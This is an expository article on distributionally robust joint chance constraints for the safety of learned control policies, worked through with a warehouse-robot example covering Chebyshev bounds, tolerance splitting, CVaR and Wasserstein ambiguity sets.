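# Distributionally robust joint chance constraints and the safety of learned policies

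## What a joint chance constraint on a policy says

A chance constraint requires a condition in an optimization problem to hold with at least a stated probability. Planners use one when guaranteeing the condition would be impossible or cost too much. For example, an electricity company has to schedule tomorrow's production before it knows tomorrow's demand or wind, and no affordable fleet of power stations could meet demand in every conceivable case. The company can instead look for the cheapest schedule that keeps the probability of a shortfall to at most, say, 1%.

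Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, introduced chance constraints for planning over time. They were already looking for decision rules, which determine what to do as events unfold, rather than a single fixed plan. Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, then showed that for a class of linear rules such a problem has an ordinary convex counterpart with no random elements. Much of the later work is a search for such counterparts. Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2022), in *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*, list uses in finance, healthcare, supply chains, wireless networks and power systems, and report that the accepted probability of failure is typically 5% or less.

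### Policies and safety margins

Engineers who train machines would like to make the same kind of promise about them. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a *policy*, a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, by trial and error over many practice episodes. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) represents a policy as the probability of taking each action in each situation. These probabilities depend on adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a deep network (a many-layered model whose weights are learned from data).

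A warehouse robot carries bins past people. Its policy is a deep network that takes camera images and the robot's speed as input and outputs steering and speed commands. Each delivery run has two *safety margins*, which measure how far the outcome is on the safe side of a limit and are negative when the outcome breaks it. *Clearance* is the smallest gap between the robot and any person during the run, minus the separation the site requires. *Stopping reserve* is the smallest distance, over the run, that would remain between the robot and the nearest obstacle ahead if the robot braked fully.

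Suppose that in test runs clearance has a mean of 30 cm and stopping reserve has a mean of 40 cm, each with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The operator accepts a *tolerance* ε of 5%, so both margins must stay positive in at least 95% of runs.

The robot's mean clearance is six standard deviations above zero, and its mean stopping reserve is eight standard deviations above zero. If both margins were normally distributed, about one run in a billion would break a limit. But that figure depends on the shape of the normal curve far out in its tail, where no realistic number of test runs provides data. With only the means and standard deviations, we can guarantee much less.

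### Individual and joint constraints

The operator could write the requirement as two *individual* chance constraints, one per margin, each with a 5% tolerance. Together, these can allow more than 5% of runs to fail. If the robot violates each margin in 5% of runs, the total failure rate is 5% when the same runs violate both, 9.75% when the violations are independent, and 10% when they never coincide. A *joint* chance constraint limits the total failure rate to ε by requiring all the limits to hold together with probability at least 1 − ε. *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (Miller and Wagner, 1965) is an early treatment of such constraints.

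Joint constraints are much harder to compute with than individual ones. A constraint on a single limit with a random threshold reduces to keeping one quantity above a known quantile. Küçükyavuz and Jiang report that with two or more limits and a finite list of equally likely scenarios, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. The usual workaround is to split the tolerance among the limits. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (Boole's or Bonferroni's inequality), so two individual constraints at 2.5% each imply the joint one at 5%. The split is safe, but it is stricter than necessary when failures overlap. With twenty limits, each is allowed only a 0.25% chance of failure, even if a wet floor causes nearly all the failures at once.

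Valli, Tassouli and Lisser (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Geometric Joint Chance-Constrained Optimization*, solved a power-allocation problem for an antenna system both with individual constraints and with a joint constraint, for 5 to 20 users and a tolerance of 20%. They checked each solution against 100 random scenarios. The solutions with individual constraints failed in three to five scenarios. Those with a joint constraint failed in at most one, but their objective values were about 3–7% worse. Both versions failed far less often than the tolerance allowed, so the method was cautious even with individual constraints, at least on this problem.

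### When the distribution is uncertain

A probability of 5% always refers to some distribution. The natural choice is the *nominal distribution*, which is estimated from the available data. A policy can meet its limit under that distribution but exceed it in use, because conditions in use differ from those in the tests. This difference is called a *distribution shift*.

Current robot policies are sensitive to changes in conditions. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen policies on 8,000 pairs of simulated tasks. Both runs in a pair share the same actions until a chosen moment, when the researchers make a single change to one run, such as moving the target, shifting the camera or adding an obstacle. The change reduced the task success rate by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points, depending on the policy. The policy with the highest success rate after a change fell from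 80.3% to 66.9%, and another fell from 43.4% to 0.3% when the change was sensor noise. The study measured task success, not safety, and a robot that stops when confused fails the task but may hurt nobody. Still, a violation rate measured before such a change gives little information about the rate after it.

Even without distribution shift, an optimizer searching for decisions that look good under the estimated distribution may find some that look good only because the estimate is wrong. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that several fields discovered this effect separately and gave it names such as "optimizer's curse" and "overfitting".

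Distributionally robust optimization replaces the single distribution with a set of distributions, called an *ambiguity set*, and requires the guarantee to hold for every distribution in it. Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Most early work used sets of this type, which fix the mean, the variance or similar summaries. But very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, so these sets include implausible distributions that ample data would rule out. Later researchers therefore built sets from all distributions within some distance of the nominal one, and that distance can shrink as data accumulates.

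The distributionally robust joint chance constraint on a policy then reads:

**P( m₁(π, ξ) ≥ 0, …, mₙ(π, ξ) ≥ 0 ) ≥ 1 − ε  for every P in 𝒜**

π is the policy, and ξ (xi) collects everything random in a run, such as where people walk and how slippery the floor is. Each m is a safety margin computed from what the policy does under ξ; the robot has two, so n = 2. The commas mean "and", which makes the constraint joint. P is a candidate distribution of ξ, 𝒜 is the ambiguity set, and ε is the tolerance. An equivalent form, often easier to use, requires that the *worst-case violation probability*, the highest probability of breaking at least one limit over all distributions in 𝒜, not exceed ε. If 𝒜 contains only the nominal distribution, this is the ordinary joint chance constraint.

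The designer first fixes one policy, which must then satisfy the inequality under every distribution P. Finding a separate policy that works for each distribution is not enough, although the single policy may react to what it observes.

### What the formula leaves to the designer

The modeller has to decide which random quantities ξ contains. In *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) put the randomness in disturbances that affect the system at each time step. Chen and colleagues put it in the starting situation and in how the system responds to actions, and Valli and colleagues put it in the coefficients of the costs and constraints. For the robot, the inputs (camera images, people's movements), the dynamics (braking on a given floor) and the costs (the penalty for a late delivery) could all be random.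 The choice matters because an ambiguity set over floor friction does not protect against a shifted camera.

A policy is harder to handle than a fixed plan because the situations a robot meets depend on what it did a moment earlier, and their distribution changes whenever training changes the policy. It is cleaner to define 𝒜 over causes that the policy does not influence, like friction and lighting, and to let the margins follow from them. People are hard to treat this way because they react to the robot.

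The designer also decides which limits belong to the joint event. Including every limit treats a dropped bin and a collision as equally bad, because either one counts as a failed run. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) instead sets separate chance constraints on accumulated costs, each with its own tolerance. Separate constraints better suit an operator who would accept late deliveries in 5% of runs but collisions in only 0.1%. The joint form suits limits whose violations are about equally serious, as with the robot's two margins.

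A tolerance is close to meaningless without a stated time span, because the chance of a violation can grow with the number of steps. If each step has a 0.1% chance of violation and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, over 100 steps and about 63% over 1,000. If the steps are dependent, the figure for 100 steps can lie anywhere between 0.1% and 10%. Cordiano and colleagues distinguish "stagewise" constraints, which cover only the next state, from joint or "mission-wide" ones, which cover the whole path. The robot's 5% tolerance covers a whole run. This works because each of its margins is measured at the tightest moment of the run, so a violation at any step makes the margin negative.

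Boole's inequality can split a tolerance over time just as it does over limits, so 5% per run of 100 steps becomes 0.05% per step. This is stricter than necessary, because it counts a run with several violations several times. Cordiano and colleagues avoid this by adding one bit of memory to the system, which starts at 1 and drops permanently to 0 at the first violation. Since a run can have only one first violation, the probabilities of a first violation at each step add up to exactly the probability of any violation. The requirement on whole runs then becomes a limit on a sum of expected per-step costs, which standard algorithms can handle. Over an unlimited horizon, a guarantee is possible only if the probability of a first violation falls fast enough for the total to stay below ε. A robot that runs a constant independent risk at every step can't meet this condition, because it will eventually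 fail.

An optimizer will also use up the tolerance ε if violations lower the expected cost. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. One action has cost 0 and always fails, another has cost 1 and succeeds half the time, and the constraint requires success with probability 25%. The policy with the lowest expected cost flips a coin between the two actions. It fails 75% of the time, although always taking the second action would have failed only 50% of the time. In a simulation of a delivery robot that had to succeed with probability 60%, the standard formulation likewise produced a policy that abandoned some deliveries because failed runs had a low cost. Schmid and colleagues propose counting only the cost of safe runs, arguing that the battery charge saved by a crashed machine doesn't matter. With that change, the average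 cost of a successful run fell from 21.8 to 19.7.

### Average cost and frequency of violations

Most work on safe reinforcement learning instead assigns a cost to unsafe behavior, adds it up over an episode, and requires the *average* total to stay below a threshold. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls this the standard notion, and states that it does not guarantee a low cost on every run. The paper also proves that its safety statement holds "with probability at least 1 − 2δ". That probability is over the randomness in the learning process, and the statement itself is still a limit on an average, so it is not a chance constraint.

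An average can hide frequent failures. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models, proves this with a two-valued example that transfers directly to the robot. Define a run's intrusion as the number of centimeters by which the robot comes too close to a person, and limit the average intrusion to 1 cm. Suppose the intrusion is 0 cm in 95% of runs and 18 cm in the other 5%. The average is 0.05 × 18 = 0.9 cm, which is within the limit, but a warehouse with 1,000 runs a day would have fifty serious intrusions daily.

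This policy fails a chance constraint with a 1% tolerance but just satisfies one with a 5% tolerance, so limiting frequencies instead of averages does not make up for a badly chosen ε. At either tolerance, the frequency limit does exclude a policy that comes 0.9 cm too close on every run. That policy has the same 0.9 cm average as this one, and Chen and colleagues point out that a limit on average cost can tolerate violations in all trajectories. But a frequency limit treats a violation of one millimeter the same as one of a meter, unless the designer adds a second constraint for severe cases.

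A strict enough limit on the average cost also limits how often runs contain a violation. Chen and colleagues define the cost as the share of time steps that a run spends in an unsafe state. In a run of 100 steps, any violation makes that share at least 1%, so if the average share is at most 0.05%, at most 5% of runs can contain a violation. The converse does not hold. A policy that enters the unsafe state in only 1% of runs, but stays there for half of each of those runs, has an average share of 0.5%. That is ten times the average limit, even though the policy easily meets the 5% frequency limit. Using the average limit to enforce the frequency limit can therefore rule out good policies.

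Averages became standard partly for a practical reason. Training adjusts a network's weights along a gradient, the direction in which a quantity changes fastest, and Chen and colleagues suggest that averages prevailed because no gradient formula was available for the probability of a safe episode. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) obtain such gradients for a wide class of constraints on whole episodes, by scoring complete episodes and making the actions in them more or less likely accordingly. They ran policies trained with their method on a humanoid robot and a small drone, though they acknowledge that the experiments do not meet all the assumptions of their theory. It is therefore feasible to train with a limit on how often violations occur, but the limit applies to their frequency under the distribution that produced the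 training episodes, which for these robots came from a simulator.

### Two kinds of neural network

Operations researchers have solved robust joint chance constraints with what they call neural networks, but the term can be misleading. Valli and colleagues use a *projection neural network*, which is at its core a system of differential equations. Its variables are the decision itself, for example the length, width and height of a box, and one multiplier per constraint that penalizes violations of it. From any starting point, the variables change until they settle at values that satisfy the conditions for an optimum. Nothing in this network is learned from data, although Valli and colleagues also describe a trained variant that solves many versions of a problem at once.

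The robot's deep network may have millions of weights, which come from training and affect the margins only indirectly, through every action the robot takes during a run. Proving that a projection network finds the best box is not enough to establish whether training finds safe weights.

The ambiguity set is separate from the solver and might carry over even where the solver does not. Including one in a training constraint might make the trained policy safer under shift. The robot would be trained until both margins hold in 95% of runs under every distribution in 𝒜, then moved to a warehouse with smoother floors and busier aisles. The guarantee holds in the new warehouse only if 𝒜 contains the distribution there. Even then, someone has to compute, or at least bound, the worst-case violation probability of a deep network policy, and training has to find weights that keep that probability at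 or below 5%. The robot must also still deliver bins, since one that never leaves its charging station could satisfy the constraint for almost any ambiguity set.

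## Ambiguity sets built from means and covariances

The simplest ambiguity sets in wide use contain every distribution with a given mean and covariance. For one safety margin, the worst-case violation probability over such a set depends only on k, the margin's mean divided by its standard deviation. The robot's clearance has k = 6 and its stopping reserve has k = 8.

### The one-sided Chebyshev bound

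Suppose that a margin m has a positive mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and that m is zero or negative in a share p of runs. Take any number t ≥ 0 and consider the quantity (μ + t − m)². Its average over all runs is σ² + t². In every run with m ≤ 0 it is at least (μ + t)², so those runs alone contribute at least p(μ + t)² to the average. Therefore p(μ + t)² ≤ σ² + t². This holds for every t, and t = σ²/μ gives the lowest limit on p:

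**p ≤ σ² / (σ² + μ²) = 1 / (1 + k²)**

This is the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, also called Cantelli's inequality. It limits clearance violations to 1/37 of runs (2.70%) and stopping violations to 1/65 (1.54%).

The 2.70% bound can't be lowered using the mean and standard deviation alone. Suppose clearance is 30.83 cm in 97.3% of runs and 0 cm in the rest. The mean is then 30 cm and the standard deviation 5 cm, as in the robot's tests. A clearance of zero still counts as safe, but moving the zero-clearance runs slightly below zero makes them violations and barely changes the mean or standard deviation, so the violation probability can come as close to 2.70% as we like.

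Larger violations must be rarer. In a run where the robot comes 30 cm closer to a person than the site allows, the clearance is twelve standard deviations below the mean, and the same inequality limits such runs to 0.69% of the total.

### From the bound to a safety factor

Requiring 1/(1 + k²) ≤ ε and solving for k turns the bound into a condition on the mean:

**μ ≥ √((1 − ε)/ε) · σ**

The square root is a safety factor, the number of standard deviations by which the margin's mean must exceed zero. The required factor is much smaller if the margin is normally distributed.

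| Tolerance ε | Factor, normal distribution | Factor, any distribution | Mean clearance needed if σ = 5 cm (normal / any) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 4.36 | 8.2 cm / 21.8 cm |
| 1% | 2.33 | 9.95 | 11.6 cm / 49.7 cm |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 31.6 | 15.5 cm / 158 cm |

The gap widens because the tail of a normal distribution thins out very fast. Without assuming normality, a tolerance ten times smaller requires a factor about three times larger. At a 5% tolerance, the robot passes on each margin individually, but an operator who accepts collisions in only 0.1% of runs would need an average spare clearance of more than 1.5 meters.

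The condition is also convenient for optimization. Let the margin depend linearly on the random quantities, m = a(x)ᵀξ + b(x), where x is the decision and ξ has mean ξ̄ and covariance matrix Σ. The robust chance constraint is then exactly

**a(x)ᵀξ̄ + b(x) ≥ √((1 − ε)/ε) · √(a(x)ᵀΣa(x))**

If a and b are linear in x, this is a second-order cone constraint, a convex type that standard solvers handle quickly. Küçükyavuz and Jiang credit the result to El Ghaoui and colleagues and call it perhaps surprising, because the robust problem can be easier than the ordinary one. Hanasusanto, Roitch and colleagues (2015) point out in *Ambiguous Joint Chance Constraints under Mean and Dispersion Information* that even checking one linear chance constraint for one fixed decision is #P-hard when ξ is known to be uniformly distributed over a box, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist.

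The Cantelli bound requires only the mean and standard deviation of the margin, so 2.70% remains valid when the robot's clearance is not a linear function of floor friction or people's movements, as is especially likely when a deep network steers. Without linearity, however, the operator loses the formula that links the mean and standard deviation to the decision and to the causes in ξ. Someone therefore has to measure both again after every change to the network's weights or the floor.

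### Dividing the tolerance among the limits

A joint constraint leaves open how much of the tolerance each limit may use. If limit i gets the share εᵢ, its margin needs kᵢ ≥ √((1 − εᵢ)/εᵢ). Valli and colleagues use one of two rules for the shares:

- Product rule, for independent limits: (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − εₙ) ≥ 1 − ε
- Sum rule, for any dependence: ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ ≤ ε

The sum rule is the Bonferroni split. The robot fails under an equal split, because a 2.5% share for clearance requires a factor of 6.24, or a mean clearance of 31.2 cm, and the robot has only 30 cm. The stopping reserve needs a share of only 1.54%, so shares of 3% for clearance and 2% for stopping would satisfy both conditions. A finished policy doesn't require a search for such a split, because one exists whenever the separate bounds add up to at most ε. Here they add up to 4.24%, so the robot passes.

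Assuming independence would help very little. The product rule lowers the robot's total from 4.24% to 4.20%. With 5% split equally among twenty limits, it lowers the safety factor from 20.0 to 19.7. Independence is also doubtful for this robot, since a wet floor affects both margins.

Xie, Ahmed and Jiang (2019), in *Optimized Bonferroni approximations of distributionally robust joint chance constraints*, prove that the sum rule with the best split is exact when each limit has its own random quantities and the ambiguity set does not restrict how they depend on each other, because the set then includes a distribution whose failures never coincide. For the robot, this distribution has clearance just below zero in 2.70% of runs, stopping reserve just below zero in another 1.54%, and both margins at comfortable values in the remaining 95.76%. Hanasusanto and colleagues show more generally that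 the worst case can be found by considering only distributions with one point per limit plus one more, which is normally the safe one.

If the operator also knows how the margins vary together, the sum rule can be too strict. If the robot's two margins were perfectly correlated, stopping reserve would always be 10 cm more than clearance, because the two have the same standard deviation, and it could never fail unless clearance failed too. The true worst case would then be 2.70%, not 4.24%. *Distributionally robust joint chance constraints with second-order moment information* (Zymler, Kuhn and Rustem, 2011) works through the case of perfectly correlated limits, where the best split gives every limit ε/n, although each could safely have the whole of ε. With twenty such limits at 5%, the sum rule requires a factor of 20.0 when 4.36 would be enough. Knowing that the correlation is near zero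 hardly helps, because the margins in the robot's worst distribution above have a correlation of only −0.02.

Xie and colleagues prove that choosing the decision and the shares together is strongly NP-hard in general, but they also identify cases in which the problem is convex. If the random quantities affect only the thresholds and do not multiply the decisions, the problem is convex for any tolerance up to 75%. If they multiply the decisions and the thresholds are constant, the limit depends on how far the mean of the random coefficients lies from zero. It is 25% when the mean is zero and about 4.4% when the mean is one standard deviation away. A problem that does not meet these conditions may still be convex.

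Engineers use both equal and optimized splits. *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Optimization for Networked Microgrids* (2021) rejects the equal split as very conservative and optimizes the shares along with the schedule. *Distributionally Robust Frequency Constrained Scheduling for an Integrated Electricity-Gas System* (2021) does the same for wind farms, each with its own mean and variance, a case where the sum rule is exact. By the result of Xie and colleagues, the resulting constraint is convex at any ordinary tolerance because the randomness affects only the thresholds, although the paper describes it as nonconvex. Some papers still use the equal split as a simple baseline, such as *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026).

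### When the mean and covariance are uncertain too

So far the set has contained only distributions with exactly the estimated mean and covariance. It covers a change in the shape of the distribution but not a change in its mean. Valli and colleagues use a larger set, with two size parameters for each limit:

- (E[ξ] − ξ̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (E[ξ] − ξ̄) ≤ γ₁, so the true mean lies within √γ₁ standard deviations of the estimate in every direction
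- Cov(ξ) ⪯ γ₂Σ, so the true variance in any direction is at most γ₂ times the estimate

Written for a single margin, the robust constraint becomes

**μ ≥ (√γ₁ + √γ₂ · √((1 − ε)/ε)) · σ**

and the worst-case violation probability becomes 1 / (1 + (k − √γ₁)²/γ₂), as long as k is larger than √γ₁. Setting γ₁ = 0 and γ₂ = 1 gives back the Cantelli bound. An error in the mean adds the same amount to the factor at every tolerance. An error in the variance multiplies the safety factor, so it costs more when the tolerance is small.

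The robot can tolerate little of either. Suppose both means could be 1 cm lower than measured and both standard deviations could be 5.5 cm instead of 5 cm, which corresponds to γ₁ = 0.04 and γ₂ = 1.21. The bounds then rise to 3.47% and 1.95%, a total of 5.42%, and the robot no longer passes. Errors of this size are quite possible after a short test. With 100 runs and roughly normal margins, the standard error is 0.5 cm for the mean and about 0.35 cm for the standard deviation.

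The same parameters can represent distribution shift. If smoother floors in a new warehouse reduced the mean stopping reserve by 10 cm, its bound would rise to 2.70% and the total to 5.41%. To cover that change in advance, the operator would have to set γ₁ = 4 for the stopping reserve. The formula gives the bound for any γ₁ and γ₂ but does not help the operator choose them.

### Worst-case conditional value-at-risk

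The sum rule does not use correlations, even when the covariance matrix contains them. Zymler and colleagues use them through *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), which at level ε is the average loss in the worst fraction ε of cases. The loss here is the negative of the margin. If more than 5% of runs broke the limit, every run in the worst 5% would have a positive loss, so their average loss would be positive too. Requiring the CVaR at 5% to be zero or less is therefore enough to keep violations at or below 5%.

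In general, this requirement is stricter than the chance constraint because it also penalizes the size of violations. For a single limit, however, the two are equivalent over a mean-covariance set. The highest CVaR over the set is √((1 − ε)/ε) · σ − μ, which is zero or less exactly when the Cantelli condition holds. Zymler and colleagues prove this equivalence for margins that are linear, quadratic or convex in the random quantities.

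For several limits, the method multiplies each loss by a positive scaling parameter and applies CVaR to the largest result. The scaling doesn't change which runs fail, but it changes the average that CVaR computes, so some scalings give a tighter approximation than others. For fixed scalings, the worst-case CVaR constraint is a semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices that solvers can handle. With the best scalings, the approximation is exact except in degenerate cases.

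Optimizing the scalings and the decision together is a *biconvex* problem, meaning that it is convex in either one when the other is fixed, but not necessarily in both together. Zymler and colleagues alternate between optimizing one and the other. The objective never gets worse from one step to the next, but the procedure may not reach the best solution. When the policy is already fixed, only the scalings need to be optimized, and that problem is convex.

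They tested the method on a water reservoir that sells hydropower over five periods. The water level had to stay between two thresholds in every period, which makes ten limits. A small policy set the releases as linear functions of the inflows observed so far. At a tolerance of 5%, the guaranteed expected profit was 54.5, against 45.2 with an equal Bonferroni split. The gain reached 25% at a tolerance of 9% but was zero at 1%, the strictest tolerance. The computation took up to 18 seconds, compared with under one second for the equal split. The method requires the water level to be linear in the inflows, which the linear release rule ensures. Replacing that rule with a deep network would remove the structure that makes the semidefinite program possible.

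### The price of an implausible worst case

All these guarantees protect against distributions that hardly anyone would expect in practice. An operator who has seen clearances anywhere between 15 and 45 cm knows that the tests did not come from a distribution with only two values. If the true failure rate were 4.24%, 100 runs without a failure would occur only 1.3% of the time. Yet more data does not improve the guarantee if the mean and standard deviation stay the same. After a million such runs without a failure, the bound for clearance is still 2.70%.

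The general shape of the two-point distribution is still a reasonable concern, even though its exact two values are implausible. A learned policy may behave very consistently until it meets a rare trigger, such as an unfamiliar reflection, and then fail. Its margins would form a tight cluster with a few failures far away, which is roughly the pattern the bound guards against.

The most effective way to tighten the bound is to assume that the margin is *unimodal*, or that its distribution has a single peak. A one-sided form of the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality then multiplies the Cantelli bound by 4/9 for any k above about 1.3. This lowers the robot's total from 4.24% to 1.88% and the safety factor at a 5% tolerance from 4.36 to 2.81. Küçükyavuz and Jiang describe a power-dispatch study with two wind farms in which assuming unimodality consistently lowered the optimal cost. The assumption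 is often natural for forecast errors but riskier for the robot, because a rare trigger can produce a second peak on the unsafe side, which the assumption would exclude.

Knowing the range of possible values of the random quantities, their *support*, may tighten the bound a great deal or not at all. The worst-case clearance distribution puts all its probability on 0 and 30.83 cm, so if both values are physically possible, knowing the range of clearances leaves the bound at 2.70%. Support information helps when the worst case includes impossible values, such as negative friction or a person walking at 50 km/h. Zymler and colleagues extend their method to include support, but with more than one restriction on the range, their convex formulation is in general only a conservative approximation. Support also cannot replace the variance. Valli and colleagues consider sets that fix only the mean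 and require the random quantities to be nonnegative. With such a set, a total that must stay below a limit may average at most ε times that limit, or one twentieth of it at a 5% tolerance.

Replacing the covariance with another measure of spread mainly makes joint constraints easier to solve. Hanasusanto and colleagues prove that a robust joint constraint has an exact convex form under three conditions: the random quantities do not multiply the decisions, the support of the random quantities is a cone (for instance all nonnegative values), and the measure of spread doubles when all deviations double. The mean absolute deviation, unlike the variance, meets the last condition. Relaxing any one of the three makes the problem strongly NP-hard. When all three hold, much larger problems can be solved, and Hanasusanto and colleagues solved some with more than 320,000 safety conditions.

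However, the bound can get worse. For a margin with mean μ and mean absolute deviation δ, the worst-case violation probability is δ/(2μ), which falls as 1/k instead of 1/k². If the robot's margins had the mean absolute deviation of a normal distribution, about 4 cm, the bounds would be 6.6% for clearance and 5.0% for stopping, and the robot would fail.

These additions use only summaries of the test runs. Sets defined by distance from the observed distribution, such as Wasserstein balls, use the individual runs, but Küçükyavuz and Jiang note that the resulting problems are generally harder to solve.

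## Ambiguity sets built from Wasserstein distance

A *Wasserstein ball* contains all the distributions we can produce from the recorded test runs by moving probability a short distance on average.

### Distance as the cost of moving probability

To turn one distribution into another, we have to move probability from some outcomes to others. Moving a share of the probability costs that share times the distance it travels. The *1-Wasserstein distance* is the cost of the cheapest plan:

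**W(P, Q) = min E‖ξ − ξ′‖**

The minimum is over all ways of pairing outcomes ξ of P with outcomes ξ′ of Q, and ‖·‖ is the chosen norm, which measures length. If the robot's clearance dropped by 1 cm in every run, the new distribution would be 1 cm from the old one. It would also be 1 cm away if clearance dropped by 1 meter in 1% of runs and did not change in the rest.

The nominal distribution gives each of the N recorded runs a probability of 1/N, and the ball of radius r contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance r of the nominal distribution. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018) describes r as a transport budget. The right r depends on the amount of data and the distribution shift the operator expects.

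The Wasserstein ball includes distributions with outcomes that no test run produced. A Kullback–Leibler ball, which limits how much the probabilities of outcomes may change, contains only distributions over the outcomes already recorded. If all 100 test runs were safe, the worst-case violation probability over the Kullback–Leibler ball would be zero at any radius.

### The worst case for a fixed policy

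For a fixed policy, the worst case can be found by imagining an opponent who uses the transport budget to cause as many violations as possible. The opponent gains nothing by moving a run from one safe outcome to another, or by pushing it past the nearest unsafe one, so only the run's distance to the *unsafe set* matters. Under a joint constraint, this set contains every outcome that breaks at least one limit. The distance dᵢ for run i is therefore the smallest of its distances to breaking each limit, and it is zero if the run already broke one.

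Moving all of run i into the unsafe set uses dᵢ/N of the permitted average distance r. Multiplying by N gives a total budget of rN, and the opponent's problem becomes:

**maximize (v₁ + … + v_N)/N  subject to  d₁v₁ + … + d_N v_N ≤ rN  and  0 ≤ vᵢ ≤ 1**

Here vᵢ is the share of run i's probability that the opponent moves. Choosing these shares is a *fractional knapsack problem*, which means filling a bag of limited capacity with items that can be cut into pieces. The best method is to take the items with the most value per unit of weight first. Every run has the same value, 1/N of violation probability, so the opponent starts with the closest runs. If a plan moved part of a distant run while part of a closer one stayed in place, moving an equal amount of the closer run instead would produce the same violation probability with less transport.

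The calculation has four steps:

1. Sort the distances from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest number j of runs whose distances add up to at most rN.
3. Spend what is left of the budget on a share p of the next run, where p is the remainder divided by that run's distance.
4. The worst-case violation probability is (j + p)/N, or 1 if the budget covers every run.

As with the Chebyshev bound, it makes no difference that a margin of exactly zero still counts as safe.

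For the robot, let the random vector consist of two margins, clearance and stopping reserve, both in centimeters. The smallest change that makes a run unsafe reduces its smaller margin to zero, so the run's distance to the unsafe set equals that margin. Suppose all 100 test runs were safe and the six smallest distances were 14, 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 cm.

| Radius r | Budget rN | Runs moved in full | Left over | Share of the next run | Worst-case violation probability |
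|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 cm | 80 cm | 4, costing 68 cm | 12 cm | 12/22 = 0.55 | 4.5% |
| 1 cm | 100 cm | 5, costing 90 cm | 10 cm | 10/24 = 0.42 | 5.4% |

With a tolerance of 5%, the robot passes at a radius of 0.8 cm and fails at 1 cm.

A given tolerance ε allows a shorter test. The policy fails only if the opponent can move more than εN runs within a total distance of rN, so it passes exactly when the εN smallest distances add up to at least rN. Equivalently, **the average of the εN smallest distances must be at least r/ε**. (If εN is not a whole number, the last distance counts in part.) The robot's five smallest distances average 18 cm, so the largest radius at which it passes is 0.05 × 18 = 0.9 cm. The test requires a positive radius, because at r = 0 it would pass even a policy that failed in every run.

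A failed test run counts as a distance of zero, so it uses up part of the tolerance without using any of the radius. If three of the 100 runs had broken a limit and the next two distances were 14 and 16 cm, the five smallest distances would add up to only 30 cm, and the largest passing radius would fall to 0.3 cm. A strict tolerance also reduces the largest passing radius. At 0.1%, εN is a tenth of one run, and the robot passes only up to a radius of 0.014 cm even with no failures.

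### What the joint calculation saves, and what the ball costs

The sum rule, which was exact for some mean-covariance sets, can be far too strict here. Suppose stopping reserve is always 10 cm more than clearance, so that the smallest clearances are 14, 16 and 18 cm and the smallest stopping reserves are 24, 26 and 28 cm. At a radius of 0.8 cm, the separate worst cases are 4.5% for clearance and 3.1% for stopping, which add up to 7.6%, but the joint worst case is still 4.5%. The sum is too large because it allows the distribution to shift by the full radius twice, once for each limit.

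Even so, the ball is a conservative way to guard against a uniform change. If smoother floors shortened every stopping reserve by 10 cm, the new distribution would be 10 cm from the nominal one, so the ball would need a radius of at least 10 cm. Suppose the smaller margin is roughly normal, with a mean of 30 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. The worst-case violation probability over that ball is then about 40%, because the ball also includes distributions that concentrate the same total shift on 40 runs out of 100 and move them into the unsafe set. The uniform drop itself would cause almost no violations. The mean-covariance set that allowed for the same drop gave a bound of 5.41%.

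### Optimizing the decision

So far the distances were fixed numbers. When an optimizer chooses a decision x, every distance depends on x. The test on the smallest distances then takes this form, with auxiliary variables t and sᵢ:

**εN·t − (s₁ + … + s_N) ≥ rN,  dᵢ(x) ≥ t − sᵢ,  sᵢ ≥ 0**

The variable t is a cutoff, and sᵢ is at least the amount by which the distance in run i falls short of t. For the robot with t = 22 cm, the left-hand side is 5 × 22 − (8 + 6 + 4 + 2) = 90 cm, the sum of the five smallest distances.

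These constraints would be convex if each distance were a concave function of the decision. Take linear limits in which the random quantities affect only the thresholds, so that the margin for limit m is bₘᵀξ + cₘ − aₘᵀx. The distance is then

**dᵢ(x) = max{ 0, minₘ (bₘᵀξᵢ + cₘ − aₘᵀx) / ‖bₘ‖\* }**

The numerator is the margin in run i. The denominator, a *dual norm*, is the fastest rate at which the margin can fall per unit of movement in ξ. A minimum of linear functions is concave, but the outer maximum breaks the concavity because it keeps the distance at zero however badly a run fails. The optimizer therefore has to make a binary choice for each run about whether to let it fail.

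Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann use one binary variable per run to record whether the optimizer gives up that run. If it does, a large constant, usually called M, switches off the run's margin requirement. The result is a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. It is linear if the norm sums the absolute changes or takes the largest one. An ordinary joint chance constraint on the same data already needs N binary variables, so robustness adds only 2N + 1 continuous variables and 2N linear constraints.

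Weijun Xie independently derived similar mixed-integer formulations. *Convex Chance-Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Shen and Jiang, 2021) restates his starting point as the requirement that r/ε plus the CVaR of the negative distance be zero or less. This is the test on the average of the smallest distances, written in different notation. According to Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, their formulation of the joint constraint needs fewer binary variables than Xie's.

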